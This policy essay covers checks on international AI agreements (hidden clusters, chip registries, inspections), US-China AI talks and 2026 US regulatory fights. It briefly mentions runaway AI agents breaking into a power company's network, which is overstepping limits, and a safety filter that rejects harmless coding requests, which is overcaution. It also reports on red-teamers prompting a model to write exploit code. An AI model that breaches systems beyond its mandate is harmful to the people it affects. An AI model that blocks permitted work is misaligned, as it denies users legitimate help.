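A cluster of 100,000 H100s is a reasonable test of Koonin's claim that AI leaves inspectors nothing to check, since at peak speed it could repeat the largest known training run in about a month. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts its power draw at about 130 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses add perhaps 15%:

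130 megawatts × 1.15 ≈ 150 megawatts

About 125,000 American homes use that much electricity on average. At Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt, the computing equipment would cost nearly $6 billion.

A government could hide the power supply of an undeclared data center. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate power in the low hundreds of megawatts, so a military site might not need the public grid at all. Heat is harder to hide, because almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the site must release. An infrared satellite may detect it even if the building is underground. The builders would also need 12,500 eight-chip servers, along with transformers and cooling equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records to look for undeclared sites.

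A government could probably best disguise a training site by making it look ordinary. It could declare the site a commercial cloud data centre or put it beside an aluminium smelter, which may use more power than the chips do. Foreign analysts would then know about the building but be wrong about what happened inside. So Koonin is mistaken that frontier training leaves nothing to inspect, but he is right that observation from outside cannot establish what the chips are doing.

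### What inspectors could still miss

Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from a cluster's power use, network traffic and processor activity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites 95% accuracy across ten model designs. By one older estimate, about 500 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts. If inspectors applied such a tool to all of them and five were secretly breaking a limit on training, a tool that was right 95% of the time about both honest and dishonest sites would probably flag all five, along with about 25 innocent sites. Thirty visits would be manageable. But the 95% figure comes from clusters whose operators were not trying to fool anyone, and no one has systematically tested how far accuracy falls when operators try to avoid detection.

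Small projects are much harder to find. BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, used an average of about 150 kilowatts in training, a thousandth of the power of the site above. A state could also split 100,000 chips among a hundred buildings of 1.5 megawatts each. Training would be slower because the buildings would have to exchange data constantly, but no single building would stand out. Whistleblowers and records of who has handled each chip could still expose such a scheme.

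Any count of chips would be incomplete from the start. Smugglers have already brought chips into China, probably enough for several secret clusters, and the count would miss them unless China admitted to having them.

Limits on training don't affect models that already exist. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte drive, and Commey points out that nobody can recall copied weights. An agreement could still limit how many copies a state runs at once, because running them takes chips.

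The largest problem in the long run is that a given ability needs less power every year. Chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, and better algorithms cut the necessary compute about threefold. An ability that requires 150 megawatts today would therefore require this much in three years:

150 ÷ (1.6³ × 3³) ≈ 1.4 megawatts

Inspectors could not search every site that small, so an agreement would stay practical for longer if it limited only the largest training runs.

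### Methods of checking

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, infrared and power monitoring | Where the large sites are | Cannot identify the type of computing | Usable now |
| Cloud records and workload classification | What kind of work a cluster does | Depends on an honest operator | Usable now in cooperative clouds |
| Inspections and cameras | Whether the chips match the declaration and stay in place | Needs the host state's consent | Technically usable now |
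| Whistleblowers and spies | Secret sites and false declarations | Luck | Less than a year |
| Chip registry and custody records | Who holds each chip | Misses chips that disappeared earlier | Near-term engineering |
| On-chip records | How many operations a chip has performed | Owners may tamper with them | Years of research |

Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a random sample. If a state has secretly removed 1% of the chips from a site and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. They would need a reliable list of serial numbers, which the few companies that make advanced chips could supply.

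The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear plants match their declared designs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes the same check for data centres, so that inspectors would notice a hidden room full of servers. Cameras could then watch for anyone removing chips or tampering with the monitoring equipment between visits.

H100 chips already have counters that record the operations they perform, but engineers designed these counters for finding faults, and owners can access them through the chip's software. A stronger design would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it would monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Nobody has built a working version. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the seal need not be unbreakable, as long as inspectors can tell if someone breaks it.

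Inspections also raise a political problem. Since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, most inspections would take place there. American officials would have to let foreign or international inspectors into buildings that hold the country's most valuable models.

### What should states agree on?

Koonin models narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons, on the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Such bans fit states' self-interest because states would give up little by accepting them, but the bans are harder to verify than he implies. Screening works because a laboratory has to order physical DNA, whereas a state could design a pathogen with one copy of a model on a few chips, and satellites would not detect this. Limits on giant data centres are much easier to check, but states would give up much more by obeying them.

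Two other Hoover Institution papers, which Koonin summarises, go further. The historian Niall Ferguson argues that the races between companies and between superpowers are dangerous enough to justify a rapid move to détente between the United States and China, built on AI arms control. Philip Zelikow, Eric Schmidt and colleagues doubt that past arms control is a good model. They propose that a coalition of states and companies assess threats and develop countermeasures together. A coalition can start without China's consent, so it would be much quicker to set up. It would reduce the damage from some attacks, but it would not slow the race and might convince Beijing that it had to speed up.

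*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes what strict arms control might involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips to enforce the limits, and restrict dangerous research. People would keep the AI they already have. The research restrictions would be the hardest to check, because many algorithmic innovations need only a few chips, which would fit in an office.

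Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes access to the most advanced chips as the reward for accepting oversight. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified countries could import those chips. He notes that every item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export rules, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The plan could start with a registry and random audits, although he expects the full system to take years or decades.

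The offer would appeal to Malaysia or the Gulf states, which cannot make advanced chips. It is less likely to persuade China, which has itself restricted imports of American chips to build up its own industry. It also gives no one leverage over the United States, which controls much of the supply.

Abiri accepts that states compete and asks whether deregulation helps them win. He says it would have to produce a lasting lead, remove rules that slow innovation, and bring a net gain in security, and he rejects all three claims. He overstates the case against a lasting lead, since the United States has kept its lead for years, even though China soon matches each American model. Whether rules slow innovation depends on the rule, because a reporting duty slows development only a little and a training cap slows it a great deal.

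His third point is the most persuasive. If an American model helps criminals shut down an American hospital, a seven-month lead over the best Chinese model does not protect the patients. This risk lowers the value of racing alone in the game above. A government can therefore adopt light safeguards out of self-interest, without waiting for a treaty, though this does not show that a state should accept every burdensome limit.

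### What governments have agreed

In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that it aims to make AI beneficial, safe and fair. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), the founders include Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, and China has promised 5,000 training places over five years. Of the founders named in these reports, only China has labs near the frontier. WAICO may spread skills and give China more influence over standards, but its published aims do not include limiting what labs may build.

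Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed at a May summit to start AI talks between their governments. In September the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

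The channel would matter most in a case like OpenAI's July break-in. If runaway American AI agents entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick, believable explanation could prevent retaliation, but it would not give either side a reason to build AI more slowly.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account called for keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has published rules or a way to check them. In November 2024, Xi had reached a narrower understanding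 with President Biden that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies came into force on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week. Both governments still promised more cooperation on AI. They seem able to keep the chip dispute separate from the AI talks, at least while the talks don't require either side to give up computing power.

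### Does rivalry respond to events?

Governments' willingness to talk can change within weeks. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump dismissed fears of extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both sides then softened their language before the September agreement. The incidents cannot explain the whole change, because the two governments had planned the dialogue before most of the incidents became public. They better explain the incident channel, which Bessent made a priority in the days before the summit.

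Talks also depend on individual political leaders. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI gives him more freedom to approve talks. This fits the experimental finding about players who fall behind, and suggests that a government might lose interest in restraint if it lost its lead. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

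The underlying competition has changed much less. American chip controls have continued under two presidents, and neither the United States nor China has slowed its labs for the other's sake. Minval Politika's summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article describes an unspoken consensus in Beijing that hostility will return when Trump leaves office, if not sooner. Chinese officials therefore want practical achievements that a later American president might choose to keep.

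Trump's term ends in January 2029. Developing reliable on-chip records could take at least until then, so an agreement that depended on his relationship with Xi would have to use chip registries, satellites and inspections instead. Governments could prepare these without first agreeing on a limit. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to develop guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to check compliance. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

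## How fast rules arrive and how long they last

Governments need time to turn an idea for inspections, liability or a training cap into a rule, and the AI industry keeps growing in the meantime. Since 2024, quarterly additions of compute have doubled about every nine months. If a rule takes *m* months to go from proposal to force, then at that pace:

growth in new compute = 2^(*m* ÷ 9)

California took 23 months to get from its first frontier AI bill to a law in effect. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Wiener returned with the lighter SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. In 23 months, new compute doubles 2.6 times, growing roughly sixfold. The veto caused about half of the delay, since SB 53 itself took only 12 months.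 A state can evidently act within a year if the governor agrees, at least on duties to publish and report.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce it against developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. The original proposal had no rules for such models. Legislators wrote most of those rules after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which they could do because they were already considering the bill. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027.

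| Measure | Proposal to force | Growth in new compute at the current pace | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement against general-purpose models | 63 months | 128-fold | Still in force |
| SB 1047, then SB 53 | 23 months | 6-fold | Still in force |
| AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports | 4 months | 1.4-fold | Officials dropped it before the compliance date |
| Rule on chips rented to Chinese companies | 3 days | Negligible | Still in force after a few weeks |
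| President Biden's 2023 order on AI | Same day | None | President Trump revoked it after 15 months |
| Letter to Anthropic on model exports | Same day | None | The Commerce Department withdrew it after 18 days |

For the last four measures the clock starts at publication or delivery, so the table leaves out the time officials spent drafting them.

Rules that need few people's agreement are quick to make and easy to undo. A cabinet secretary who can send a letter alone can also withdraw it, whereas repealing a statute usually takes two chambers and an executive. But how long a rule lasts also depends on political support. An agency made the chip controls, and their core has survived a change of president. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase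 State AI* (2026), xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original law, but no court had ruled.

### The letter that took two models offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

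The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the main demand: "until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain the danger. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

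Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, privately tell one company that it needs an export licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that these letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order on model testing. A clause in the White House text rules out reading one section of the order as authority for mandatory licensing, but it does not cover the rest of the order, and Lutnick relied on export law.

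#### Why Lutnick withdrew it

The dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The administration believed Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Kessler said the government based the decision on its own assessment of the risk, but he did not describe the findings.

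On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He wrote that the company had made significant progress and that suitable safeguards were in place. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5, however, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. In a letter that day, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to find and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models.

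Anthropic had also trained a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but rejected more harmless coding requests. If weaker models could do the same work, the filter cannot have denied attackers much. The promises about future models probably mattered more to the government than the filter did. However, the only detailed public account of the technique comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play it down.

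The letter was in force for 18 days, but its influence lasted longer. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, without a public order. Kessler told the House committee that labs now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing process. The letter restricted who could use two finished models, and none of these actions stopped a lab from training a stronger one.

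#### A weak legal basis

Lutnick cited both a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* calls it unprecedented to use those grounds against every foreigner.

It is also unclear whether answering a prompt exports anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably does not, because users see the model's reply but never its weights or code. The government could answer that rivals can copy a model through distillation. The essay compares this to software, where engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version does not count as an export. An American customer of Anthropic with employees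 in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week later, so the courts may never settle the question, and a future secretary could try to impose the requirement again.

Five Democratic senators complained in August that such unpredictable decisions would drive customers to Chinese models. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), they requested a statute with public standards and asked how a company could appeal. Allies have a similar worry. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that foreign businesses and governments lost access without warning or contractual remedy. Among other precautions, they advise small and middle powers to hedge with open-weight models, which Washington cannot switch off.

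### Orders that change with a phone call

The June order on model testing nearly did not happen. Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony when some company executives were already flying to Washington. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary reviews would become compulsory licensing.

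The leaked draft was already voluntary and included the clause against licensing. The main known change in the version Trump signed 12 days later was that the government's early access fell from 90 days to 30. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits the shorter period to Sacks, a well-connected opponent.

A president also cannot override state laws by decree, which limited what Trump's order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws could do. Overriding them, known as pre-emption, requires federal law, and the Senate had already voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). So the order created a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened to withhold some broadband grants from those with "onerous"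 laws.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later anyway. Utah was more responsive to White House pressure. In February 2026 the White House told a state senate leader that a bill with duties like California's was "unfixable", and the bill died after passing a House committee without dissent. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then beat a sitting senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back in 2027, so the White House may have delayed Utah's law by only a year or so.

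#### Should federal law be a ceiling or a floor?

Congress could settle the matter with a statute. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Fiefia objects to such a freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (quoted in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026)). At the current pace, new compute would double four times in three years, a 16-fold increase.

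The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would cover developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum instead, so that states could keep any law that protected the public more.

A floor would give companies less of the uniformity they want. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, argues that conflicting definitions and duties cost small firms the most. That argument is weak for frontier rules, since the 10²⁶ threshold exempts small firms. His association also estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is tax revenue it assumes faster AI adoption would generate.

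### Campaign money and the midterms

Both sides of this dispute spent heavily on the November 2026 elections through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these totals:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter rules | Light federal rules |
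| Backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others | Marc Andreessen and other technology investors and executives |
| Spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |

The win rates are weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Contested races are better evidence, and they do not suggest that either group could buy a result. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan although Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Leading the Future then spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost even though Republicans usually win the state easily. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes this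 as the largest general election bet by Leading the Future's side.

Money may matter more before a vote than on election day, because a legislator who expects an $8 million campaign against her may never introduce a bill. The industry could also afford far more, since Leading the Future's $54 million equals less than ten hours of OpenAI's revenue. But Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the groups were already changing tactics before the election because of a bipartisan backlash against AI.

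The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice. Wiener, who wrote California's two bills, won a House seat and will now write federal ones.

### Did 2026 open a policy window?

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) offers an explanation for why governments ignore a problem for years and then act in a rush. Kingdon argues that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Specialists refine their proposals for years while hardly anyone listens. Then a disaster or an election opens a "policy window", and an advocate with a finished proposal can present it as the answer. The window closes when attention moves on, key officials leave,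 or people believe they have dealt with the problem.

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, calls the longer pattern punctuated equilibrium. Politicians can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave most to small groups of officials and interested companies, who make only small changes. Large changes come when a subject's public image shifts and critics find a new place to challenge existing policy, such as a court or a different committee. American nuclear power is one of the book's main cases. Baumgartner and Jones later found the same pattern in government budgets, where most yearly changes are tiny but very large ones are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

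The conditions Kingdon described were largely present by the end of 2026. The July break-in at Hugging Face and the incidents after it had given the public a concrete problem, and two-thirds of voters told NBC's pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. The elections had changed who controlled Congress. Proposals were ready before the crisis, as Kingdon would expect. Obernolte and Trahan had circulated their draft more than a month before the break-in. Critics had also turned to new venues, including California's courts.

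Federal action has so far been mild. The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary. The same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that this order put no duties on companies. In December the companies agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. The accord could reduce the chance of legislation if enough members of Congress conclude that the labs now have the problem under control.

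A federal statute still has to get past a filibuster and a possible veto. With 56 Democratic senators, a bill needs four Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. If a bill introduced in January 2027 took as long as California's two attempts, it would take effect in December 2028, a month before Trump leaves office.

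States will probably act first. Democrats gained six governorships and now hold 30, and they won full control of six more state governments. So 2026 seems to have opened a policy window, but the country has not yet had the sudden, large change that Baumgartner and Jones described. A binding federal law on frontier developers by the end of 2027 would be good evidence of such a change.

### Should legislators wait?

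Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in May that the choice was between careful rules now and panicked ones later. Lutnick's letter, sent 17 days after they published, fits their warning, though they had expected an attack to cause the panic, not a disputed report about a safeguard.

Delay does the most harm when legislators start work only after a disaster. Suppose a model causes serious harm in January 2028. At California's pace, a new law would take effect in December 2029, when developers would be adding six times as much compute each quarter as in January 2028. If Congress had already given an agency the power to suspend a dangerous model, officials could act within days, under rules that companies had seen in advance. Anthropic itself wants the government to have a statutory power to block unsafe releases.

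Those who would rather wait can point to laws that aimed at the wrong target. The first draft of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models, and Colorado replaced its law before anyone had to comply with it. A threshold written in 2024 may cover the wrong models by 2027. Early rules can also become entrenched, as Collingridge feared technologies would, because companies build compliance departments around them and then resist changes that would help newcomers. A standing emergency power can be abused. When the government was vetting who could use the new models, OpenAI's Sam Altman said he did not object to safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

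Most of these objections concern details that go out of date, such as thresholds and test methods. The basic rules about who can demand information, who pays the inspectors, who can suspend a model and how a company appeals go out of date more slowly. Legislators can pass those rules now and let an agency update the details. SB 53 partly does this by having a state department recommend new definitions every year, although the legislature still has to adopt them.

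A time limit would reduce the danger of abuse. A statute could let officials suspend access to a model at once but make the order lapse after 30 days unless a judge extended it. Lutnick's letter had no end date, but he and Anthropic settled their dispute in 18 days, so a 30-day limit would have been long enough in June.
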